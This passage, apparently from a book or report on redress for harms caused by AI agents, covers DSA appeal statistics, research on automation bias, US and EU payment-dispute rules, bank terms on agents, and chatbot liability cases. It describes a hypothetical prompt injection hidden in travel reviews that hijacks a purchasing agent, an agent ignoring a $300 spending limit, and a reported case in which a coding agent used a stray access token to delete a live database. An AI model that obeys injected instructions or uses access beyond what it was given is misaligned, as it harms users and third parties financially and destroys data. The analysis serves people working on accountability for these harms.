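A fresh decision by a person helps only if that person really reconsiders the case. Social media offers the most evidence on whether reviewers do this. Platforms use software to remove enormous numbers of posts and suspend enormous numbers of accounts. People in the EU can ask the platform to review a decision, and then ask an outside body, without going to court.

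### Three steps in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. The text published by the Council of the EU entitles users to a statement of reasons and lets them complain to the platform and seek an outside review.

Article 17 requires a company that hosts other people's content to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, stops their payments or suspends their account because of what they posted. The statement must reach the user by the day the restriction starts. In it, the company must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, identify the law or company rule that the post broke, and explain why the post broke it. The company must also disclose any use of software in finding the post or making the decision, and tell the user how to challenge the result.

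Someone who reports a post as illegal gets a different notice, under Article 16, with the platform's decision and the ways to contest it. The accountancy firm KPMG found that 43 per cent of the DSA audit reports for 2024/2025 gave companies a negative opinion on this requirement.

Under Article 20, the user who lost a post and the person whose report the platform rejected can both complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. They have at least six months from the day the platform informs them of its decision. The platform must give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't rely solely on automated means. This wording probably lets software prepare an answer for an employee to approve. Very small platforms are exempt from this step and the next.

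Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to any certified outside body that covers it, even if they haven't first complained to the platform. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in highly complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement, so a platform can ignore a decision against it.

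National regulators certify the bodies, and the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. They must be independent of platforms and users, and their members' pay can't depend on who wins. Bias is still possible. Users choose the body and platforms pay for it, so a body known for siding with users might attract more business.

These steps could help someone in the EU who was in Scott Shambaugh's position. That person could report the agent's post to the platform as defamatory, complain if the platform left it up, and then go to an outside body, all without knowing who ran the agent. The steps would not help the colleague who lost his plane seat, because his case involved no content moderation.

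### Millions of complaints, thousands of outside reviews

Eight large social media platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The true number of decisions is uncertain. YouTube, for example, filed about 170,000 statements for user content it restricted on its own initiative under its rules, but counted about 30 million such actions in its own report.

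The share of automated decisions is just as unclear. TikTok labelled 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their reports describe extensive automation. So nobody outside the companies can tell whether appeals against automated decisions succeed more often than appeals against human ones.

By February 2026, users had contested 165 million content moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when the very large platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions (39 per cent), according to Maynard's tally of their own filings in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Users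 took only about 15,000 disputes to outside bodies in those six months.

Appeals Centre Europe, which is certified in Ireland and covers six platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Over half of the disputes were eligible for review, and decisions took 65 days on average. The centre asks the platform for the disputed post, and if the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default, as it did in 72 per cent of its decisions. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but the centre could examine the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them.

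A second body, User Rights in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in 2025 and found 4,281 of them inadmissible. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that missing information also determined the outcome of many of its cases. User Rights had to decide without a full review in 66 per cent of the cases where a platform should have supplied restricted content.

The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes in the complainant's favour. It varies widely.

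| Reviewer and type of case | Decisions | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very large platforms, internal complaints (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39% |
| TikTok, internal complaints (Maynard) | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube, internal complaints (Maynard) | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Appeals Centre, including default decisions (Appeals Centre Europe) | about 10,300 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre, content examined (Appeals Centre Europe) | about 2,900 | 59% |
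| Appeals Centre, suspended accounts with content examined (Appeals Centre Europe) | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases (Eder and colleagues) | not given | 84% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review (Eder and colleagues) | not given | 72% |

Platforms often do not act on a decision in the complainant's favour. They ended up treating the content as User Rights thought they should in 65 per cent of its cases. The figure was close to 90 per cent for TikTok and about 13 per cent for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Two User Rights employees co-wrote the article and have an interest in showing that the system works, so the low Meta figure is more believable.

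Appeals Centre Europe also has trouble getting platforms to carry out its decisions. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on posts, mostly hate speech, that three civil society groups had reported, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Some users do succeed. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

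### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate in the DSA data covers only the decisions that somebody contested, so Maynard overstates its value in calling it the closest thing in that data to a self-graded error rate.

TikTok's appeal figures do not show how often its decisions were wrong, because they leave out errors that nobody contested. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. It took either 169 or 259 million actions in the same period, depending on whether the public database or its own report is right. Its error rate was about 3 to 4 per cent if every uncontested decision was correct, and 46 per cent if uncontested decisions were wrong as often as contested ones.

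TikTok's own estimate is near the bottom of that range. According to Trujillo and colleagues, the company reports a precision of 97.6 per cent, meaning that about 2.4 per cent of the posts its systems flagged as violations were not violations. The estimate may be too favourable because TikTok is assessing its own systems. But a platform can be right nearly all the time and still reverse almost half of the decisions that people contest.

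Default decisions distort the rate further, because the outside bodies' results include many cases in which nobody saw the post. The 88 per cent in the table therefore mostly measures how often platforms failed to send it. The rate also depends on who complains. When Appeals Centre Europe examined posts that a Slovak digital safety group had reported as hate speech, it disagreed with the platform 84 per cent of the time. For misinformation that platforms had left up, the figure was 31 per cent. An experienced group picks strong cases, and hate speech may be easier to recognise than a false claim.

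A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent of the decisions that people contested, but some sellers may have supplied a missing document with their complaint. In those cases, the original decision was correct on the evidence available at the time.

A low success rate can also mean that the reviewers are bad. For *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid, a German organisation that supports people attacked online, reported 301 posts to five platforms after lawyers had judged each one very likely to be illegal. It filed 134 complaints about rejected reports. Only 7.2 per cent of its complaints succeeded in 2025, down from 24 per cent in 2024. The sample is small and not representative, and lawyers can disagree about what is illegal. Still, HateAid applied the same standard in both years, so the drop probably reflects the platforms'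 reviews more than the quality of their first decisions.

Speed may be part of the explanation. In 2024 TikTok answered 76 per cent of HateAid's complaints after exactly 30 minutes, which suggests software was deciding them. In 2025 Facebook and Instagram answered more than nine in ten within three days, much faster than the year before, and rejected almost all of them. Separately, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

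An operator that wants to know how often its agent is wrong has to check actions that nobody complained about. It could pick 400 of the agent's actions at random and have people judge them without knowing whether anyone had objected. If they find eight wrongful actions, the agent's error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. If the true rate is only 0.5 per cent, the sample would contain about two errors, which is too few for a useful estimate, and the operator would need to check several thousand actions.

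### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta also set up its own review body, the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that it funds through a trust. The board has published decisions since January 2021. Users who have exhausted Meta's internal appeals can apply to it, and Meta can refer cases, but the board chooses which ones to hear and decides very few. Meta must follow the board's decision on the post in question unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

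According to the Oversight Board's annual report for 2022, users submitted nearly 1.3 million appeals that year. The board decided 12 cases and overturned Meta in nine. Because it decided only about one case per 100,000 appeals and seeks out hard ones, its 75 per cent overturn rate is almost no guide to Meta's ordinary decisions. By April 2023 the board had made 191 recommendations, and Meta had at least partly carried out, or reported progress on, about two-thirds of them.

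The board's recommendations may matter more than its binding decisions. In one of the first cases, an automated system removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples. Meta restored the post once the board took the case, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway and recommended better detection of text in images, so that the software could recognise posts about breast cancer. Meta later reported that in one 30-day period, improved detection sent human reviewers 2,500 more posts that would otherwise have been removed automatically.

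In a 2022 case from Colombia, successful appeals corrected individual posts but not the error that had caused their removal. A Meta reviewer had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of banned images, and software then removed it wherever people posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 per cent won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board. An agent with a faulty instruction could repeat an error in the same way, which is another reason to search for similar cases after a successful complaint.

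### Do reviewers correct the machine or follow it?

Experiments suggest that reviewers who see a machine's answer first often repeat its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with the help of suggestions presented as an AI's. The suggestions were correct for the ten practice scans and deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. The least experienced radiologists classified 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

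Reviewers' deference may have little to do with machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; those in the third were civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. A reviewer might therefore defer just as much to a colleague who had already approved the agent's action.

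Reviewers do better when they have information the machine lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the family's records. Unlike most experiments, the study covered real decisions with real consequences, but the staff also expected to use their own judgement in their job.

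The order in which reviewers work also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including making them decide first. In the experiment, which had 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an operator that asks its reviewers which system they prefer may choose a less effective one.

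### Do appeals make a decision feel fairer?

The evidence on perceived fairness is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional loan decision by an algorithm and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

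By contrast, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) found in an online experiment on Facebook's moderation that none of the appeal designs they tested made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants also objected to things a single appeal can't change, such as the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. The two results may differ because Facebook's users already had opinions about Facebook, whereas people judging an imaginary lender have no history with it.

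Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that explanations make decisions seem fairer. Jhaver and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users of the discussion site Reddit a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Over a third didn't understand why, and those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. But moderators may explain the clearest cases more often, so the explanation might not be why those users considered the removal fair.

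Perceived fairness is a poor test of a review, because a polite rejection with a convincing explanation could satisfy someone who should have won.

### Reviewing what an agent did

A reviewer of an agent's action needs evidence that the agent didn't have or didn't use. For the cancelled booking, that means the airline's record and the colleague's complaint. Sometimes the complaint is enough. Eder and colleagues report that 36 per cent of completed cases at User Rights ended early because the platform changed its decision after receiving the complainant's side.

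The reviewer also needs enough time to read that evidence, which the five overworked employees in the earlier staffing example wouldn't have. The reviewer must be able to change the result as well, which for a booking requires access to the airline's system and a budget for a new ticket.

To keep the review independent, the reviewer should be someone who didn't approve the original action, and should form a view from the evidence before seeing the agent's conclusion. Managers shouldn't reward reviewers for overturning few decisions. An AI model can help find the relevant records, but the same model with the same instructions may well repeat the agent's error.

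The biggest difference from content moderation is that platforms can usually undo their decisions, while the operator of an AI agent often can't undo a sent message or a missed flight. A platform that keeps a copy of a removed post can restore it after 65 days, even if most of the audience has moved on. Operators should have a person check irreversible actions before they happen, or give the agent a reversible way to do the same job. The agent could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, delay outgoing emails by ten minutes, or change one passenger's ticket without cancelling the booking. If an irreversible action has already happened, reviewers can still decide whether the operator owes money.

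Notifying an outsider is also harder. Article 17 works because the platform knows whose post it removed and usually has that person's email address. People who report a post have at least seen it. The colleague saw nothing, so the travel company would have to arrange for the airline to notify him. The DSA's rule on time limits is worth copying because the six months start only when the person is informed. A deadline that ran from the cancellation could expire before an outsider learned what had happened.

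Reviewers of agents also need a different test. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own published rules, with reference to human rights. An agent's rules are often private instructions that outsiders never agreed to. If the travel company checked only whether the agent had followed the manager's request, it might conclude that the cancellation was correct. It also needs to ask whether anyone had the right to cancel the colleague's seat.

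Operators could also borrow the default decision. If the travel company can't produce a record of the cancellation within, say, a day, it should decide in the colleague's favor. This would work better inside a company than it does for the outside bodies, because the company could book him a seat itself.

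## Reversing payments and purchases made by an agent

A bank or card company can sometimes reverse an agent's purchase even when the operator and the seller both refuse to help. In the United States, the user's rights depend mainly on how they paid and on whether the law treats the purchase as their own.

Suppose a student lets an agent spend up to $300 on a flight home, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $1,900. There are three possible causes:

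- The agent misread the $300 as a preference and chose the only direct flight.
- The seller's page advertised a fare of $290, then added $1,610 in fees in small print on the last screen.
- An attacker hid instructions in a page of travel reviews, and the agent followed them and bought a ticket in the attacker's name.

In all three cases, the student should first ask the seller to cancel, since many airlines refund even non-refundable fares within 24 hours of booking. She should also cut off the agent's access and tell her bank that she has done so.

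### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. It limits a consumer's losses from an *unauthorised* transfer, meaning one that someone else initiated without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit.

There is an exception when a consumer gives another person her card or password. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, this applies even if the person exceeds what she allowed. If the student lends her brother her card for a $300 purchase and he spends $1,900, she bears the whole loss.

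The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples and doesn't mention AI agents. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the student could argue that the exception doesn't cover software. But if the agent is only a tool, the bank can reply that she made the payment herself, as if she had typed the wrong amount. If the "person" is the company that runs the agent, the exception applies. She probably loses on either reading when the agent makes a mistake.

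Banks' lawyers and lobbyists disagree about how much banks stand to lose. Lande (2026), writing for a law firm, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. *Agentic AI Payments*, a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, notes that the customer may be liable when someone with access does more than the customer intended.

The procedure favours the consumer more than the definition does. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, sets out the steps:

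1. The student reports the payment, by phone or in writing, within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank may ask her to confirm a phone call in writing within 10 business days.
2. The bank must start investigating promptly. It can't make her contact the seller or file a police report first.
3. It normally has 10 business days to finish. It can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, if it puts the money back in her account in the meantime. It may hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes that the transfer was unauthorised.
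4. If it finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it doesn't, it must explain why in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on. It can then take back the provisional credit.

The bank has to prove that the student authorised the payment. It must also check its records on her account beyond the payment instruction if they could help settle the claim. A correct password shows that someone had access, but not who used it or whether the student had given it to them.

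If the payment was unauthorised, her loss depends on how quickly she reports it. Suppose the attacker stole her online banking password from the agent and used it to buy the ticket on a Monday, and she found out that day. The table applies the limits in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025).

| What happens next | Total taken | Most she can lose |
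|---|---|---|
| She tells the bank on Tuesday | $1,900 | $50 |
| The attacker buys a second $1,900 ticket on Friday, and she tells the bank the following Monday | $3,800 | $500 |
| She ignores her statement, the attacker buys the second ticket 70 days after the bank sent it, and she then tells the bank | $3,800 | $1,950 |

In the last two rows, the bank must also show that an earlier report would have prevented the second purchase. If there is no second purchase, reporting a few weeks late doesn't raise her $50 limit. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard usually promise that consumers will lose nothing to unauthorised debit card purchases, with some exclusions.

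All this protects consumers, not companies. Citi's online agreement, for example, makes a business responsible when employees or outsiders use its login without permission.

### Credit cards and chargebacks

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, however late she reports it, and the card company has to prove that the use was authorised. Its definition of unauthorised use is narrower than the one for debit cards, because a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for her. As with debit cards, if someone exceeds the permission she gave them, she is still liable for what they spend until she tells the card company.

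Regulation Z also helps with disputes about the seller, which Regulation E mostly doesn't. The student can report a *billing error* if the seller didn't deliver what it agreed to. She must report it in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The card company has to acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and in no more than 90 days. In the meantime, she doesn't have to pay the disputed amount.

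She can also raise many of the claims she has against the seller, such as misrepresentation, against the card company. This right covers only what she still owes on the purchase when she complains. She must first try to settle with the seller, and the purchase must generally have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. Where an online purchase takes place is debatable, particularly when an agent made it from a data centre.

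In a *chargeback*, the student's bank gets the money back from the seller. The bank sends the dispute through the card network, and the seller's bank takes the amount from the seller. The seller can accept this or contest it with evidence, such as the order and the refund policy shown at checkout. If the banks still disagree, the network decides. Chargebacks work for debit and credit cards, but not for ordinary bank transfers.

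The student has no direct right to a chargeback, since the network's rules bind banks and sellers. But her bank must refund her whenever Regulation E or Regulation Z requires it, even if the bank loses the chargeback to the seller.

### The ticket under each route

| Cause | Debit or bank transfer | Credit card | Chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Probably no refund | Probably no refund | Weak |
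| Misleading page | Little help | Good claim | Good, with evidence of the page |
| Hijacked agent | Arguable | Somewhat stronger | Depends on the seller's checks |

A misread instruction is the hardest case because nobody deceived the student or the seller. The seller offered a $1,900 ticket and supplied one. The bank paid the amount the agent requested, so it doesn't help her that Regulation E also counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error. Her better claim is against the company that runs the agent, because the agent ignored her limit. She shouldn't describe the purchase as fraud to get a chargeback, since the seller could show that the booking is in her name.

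With the misleading page, the method of payment matters most. If the student paid by card, the card company may have to consider her claim that the seller misrepresented the price. If she paid by bank transfer, she would usually have to pursue the seller herself, unless the seller took more than the last screen showed, since neither she nor the agent agreed to the extra amount.

A screenshot of the page as the agent saw it is the most useful evidence in this dispute. Without it, the seller can produce a version of its checkout page that shows the fees clearly and say that the agent overlooked them. Sellers also have a fair complaint if they did display the fees clearly and the agent failed to read them. A small travel agency that loses $1,900 because of a stranger's defective AI agent is also an outsider harmed by that agent.

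If an attacker hijacked the agent, the result may depend on how. The student never gave access to a thief who copies her password and uses it elsewhere, and the commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person making it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. But if the attacker only fed the agent false instructions, the agent used access that she had given it, and the bank can rely on the exception. The commentary on credit cards is broader, because it also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud.

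I think the student should win in both versions, because she gained nothing and the attacker chose the purchase. The bank also has the burden of proof. But a bank that sees only a valid login from the usual agent may decide against her, so she needs the agent's action record to show where the instruction came from.

An outsider whose card details end up with someone else's agent has a much simpler case, because they never gave anyone access and so the exception doesn't apply.

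### Why banks began to keep agents out

In one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, dozens of times a week. The banks still let approved services read customers' balances.

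In *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Albu (2026) reports the banks' reasons for the restrictions. Bank of America wanted to settle who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and to keep a person approving money that leaves an account. It also wanted customers to be able to trace what an agent had done with their money. JPMorgan cited the danger of thousands of "rogue agents".

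Banks also worry that they will be the only ones left to pay. *AI in banking*, an article by the software vendor Backbase, reports the view of the Consumer Bankers Association's policy head that consumer AI tools "are not built for customer service or remediation". The terms of many of these tools probably also include arbitration clauses, which keep users out of court. That leaves the bank facing a claim over software it didn't build and can't inspect.

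The banks also have a commercial reason. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 per cent, when the average US checking account pays 0.1 per cent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 per cent on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings.

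Either motive could lead a bank to ban agents, so the bans alone can't show which matters more. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving customers' cash, which suggests that it objects specifically to outside agents. Concern about security could explain this, since a bank can test its own software, but so could a wish to keep the deposits.

### Terms that make the agent's acts the customer's own

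In November, several banks went further and changed their terms to deal with agents that access accounts anyway. Citi (2026) added a section on third-party agents to its online user agreement. A Korean news report, 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, provides the details for PNC and Citizens. Wells Fargo summarized its changes in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, and Truist did so in *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*.

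| Bank | Date | What the bank may treat as the customer's own act |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | November 2026 | Anything the agent does, and anything others do with a login that leaks after the customer gave it to the agent |
| PNC | 18 November 2026 | The acts of agents that the customer let in |
| Citizens | Email to customers the same week | Everything an AI assistant does |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | Requests made through an AI tool |
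| Truist | 14 January 2027 | The agent's instructions, "subject to applicable law", until the customer changes the login or withdraws permission |

Citi's version, the most detailed, makes the customer responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, except as the law otherwise permits. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent's actions were authorised, even when they contradict the customer's instructions. The section does not apply to Citi's own AI tools. A spokesperson told reporters that the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their login.

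The section covers agents that use Citi's website or app, so it applies if the agent logged in to the student's account and transferred $1,900 to a travel agency. If she gave the agent her card number and it paid on an airline's site, the ordinary rules for cards seem to apply instead.

These terms change little when an agent misreads its instructions, because Regulation E probably already makes the customer bear the loss. Truist's wording follows the regulation fairly closely and, like the regulation, lets the customer end the agent's authority.

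Citi's clause on leaked logins is much harder to defend. As Benton explains, a bank can't use an agreement to make customers liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, and customers can't waive their rights under the Act. A customer's carelessness doesn't raise those limits, even if she writes her PIN on her card. A customer hasn't given access to an attacker who steals her password from an agent, and a bank can't change that by calling the theft authorised.

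The disclaimer on investigations has a similar problem, because Regulation E requires a bank to investigate reasonably once a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer, before it can reject the claim. But terms that a court would not enforce can still do harm. A customer who reads that she is responsible for everything may let the 60 days run out without reporting the loss.

No court appears to have ruled on these terms yet, according to 송. The CFPB has not said publicly how its commentary applies to AI agents.

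Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the bans in October, though officials thought the law might need clarifying. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. By December, regulators had turned their attention to banks' liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers.

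Consumer groups had complained about weak protection before the terms changed. Rust (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America, called the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's protection for scam victims "at best thin", because it covers unauthorised transfers and scammers often persuade people to authorise the payment. The new terms could put victims of a hijacked agent in the same position. Consumer Reports (2026) surveyed 4,073 US adults and found that they thought current law left them largely unprotected from AI in finance.

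Banks can fairly object to part of this, because refunding every purchase that a customer's agent got wrong would make them insurers of software that the customer chose and someone else built. Fraud managers seem to agree that the bank is not the obvious party to pay. In a vendor's survey cited in Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), 39 per cent of them held the AI provider responsible, 20 per cent the customer, 14 per cent the merchant and 11 per cent the bank. That would support a rule under which the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the AI provider, but US law has no such rule for agents.

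### Signed mandates and agent tokens

Card networks and technology companies are trying to create better evidence of what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements:

- An **intent mandate** records what the agent may buy while the user is away, including any price limit and expiry date.
- A **cart mandate** records the exact items and price. If the user is present, they sign it before the agent pays.
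- A **payment mandate** tells the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Visa and Mastercard have put more emphasis on *tokens*, which are substitute card numbers. Under Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, each token belongs to one agent. The bank can see that an agent made the purchase, and the user can cancel the token without replacing the card. If the token has a $300 limit that the network enforces, a $1,900 purchase fails. Visa's rules for agent platforms date only from October 2026, so they have had little time to be tested in disputes.

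In the student's dispute, an intent mandate with a $300 limit would prove that the agent exceeded her permission, but Regulation E gives her no refund if she gave the agent access herself. The mandate would be more useful against the company that runs the agent, or against a seller that received the mandate and charged $1,900 anyway. It would help her with the bank only if the network's rules or the law did not count a purchase outside the mandate as hers.

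A cart mandate could count against her, because the seller would have her signature on the exact price even if she approved the $1,900 cart without reading it. A mandate for "a reasonable flight home" is too vague to settle whether $1,900 is reasonable. An attacker might also have stolen the signing key, as with other agent identifiers.

Spending limits applied before a payment therefore protect users better than evidence collected for a dispute. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes how the broker Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account with hard limits and a button to shut the agent off. Robinhood's terms still put "all risk" for the agent's orders on the user, but a student who had put $300 in such an account could lose no more than that.

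American Express's system gives the agent a token and records the user's intent, spending limit and preferred merchants, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. The company is also introducing Agent Purchase Protection, which extends its safeguards to purchases by agents. A card company that can see the user's instructions is better placed to offer this protection than a bank that sees only a login.

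### Refunds in the EU and the UK

European rules also depend on whether the payer authorised the payment, but they are more generous when she didn't. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer can lose up to €50, or everything if she was grossly negligent with her login. She generally has up to 13 months to report the payment. A record that someone used her login doesn't necessarily prove she authorised it. The UK has similar rules, but limits the payer's loss to £35 unless she was grossly negligent.

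A student who gave an agent her banking password might be worse off in Europe than in the US. A European bank could call sharing the password gross negligence, while in the US carelessness doesn't raise the limit on a customer's liability.

However, European banks often have to ask the payer to approve an online payment, in a message that shows the amount and recipient. The student would then see "$1,900" on her phone before the money left, whatever had gone wrong with the agent. If the bank skips a required check, she normally does not have to cover an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

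An opinion piece in Payment Expert (2025) describes UK law as broadly treating a mistake by an agent the customer authorised as the customer's own. UK credit cards offer more protection if a seller's page is misleading, because section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company jointly liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. This protection can fail if another company, such as the agent's operator, takes the payment and then pays the seller.

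The 14-day right to cancel online purchases in the EU doesn't cover airline tickets. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, with an article on contracts made by agents, but it is still only a proposal, so the student can't use it to cancel a ticket today.

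## Compensating losses that cannot be reversed

A bank can send a payment back, but nobody can undo a missed flight or restore files that had no backup. In those cases, the harmed person can only ask for money. If the operator refuses to pay, the harmed person has to show that someone is legally liable for the loss.

### A chatbot's advice on a bereavement fare

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline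 refused the refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

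The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer but carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The airline cited its contract terms in its defence but did not produce them, so that defence failed. It also offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's.

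The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$670.88 by the tribunal's own figures, but it made two small addition errors.

This was an easy case. Moffatt knew which company to sue, had a screenshot and was the airline's customer. The claim was small enough for a tribunal that, according to the law firm Lerners, hears disputes of up to C$5,000. Neither side used a lawyer. The tribunal found the airline careless without needing to know why the chatbot gave its answer, and the airline told it nothing about how the chatbot worked. Even so, the decision came 15 months after the flights.

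### Harder cases since then

Courts have continued to hold companies liable for their AI's statements. A German appeal court in Hamm held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's false statements and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that the court did not accept the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

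These cases concern what an AI wrote, whereas *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the actions of an agent, Perplexity's shopping assistant Comet. On 4 August 2026 a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted an order that had kept Comet off Amazon's site. The writer Goryachev summarises the ruling as saying that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. Vaughn objects in *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* that this makes users liable for whatever their agents do. Vaughn probably reads too much into the ruling, which is about access to computers, not damages, but developers are likely to cite it when somebody sues them.

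An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, would be a much harder case. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that in April 2026 a coding agent there had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's live database. The agent software came from Cursor, the model came from Anthropic, and PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it. Each company could point to something another should have done differently.

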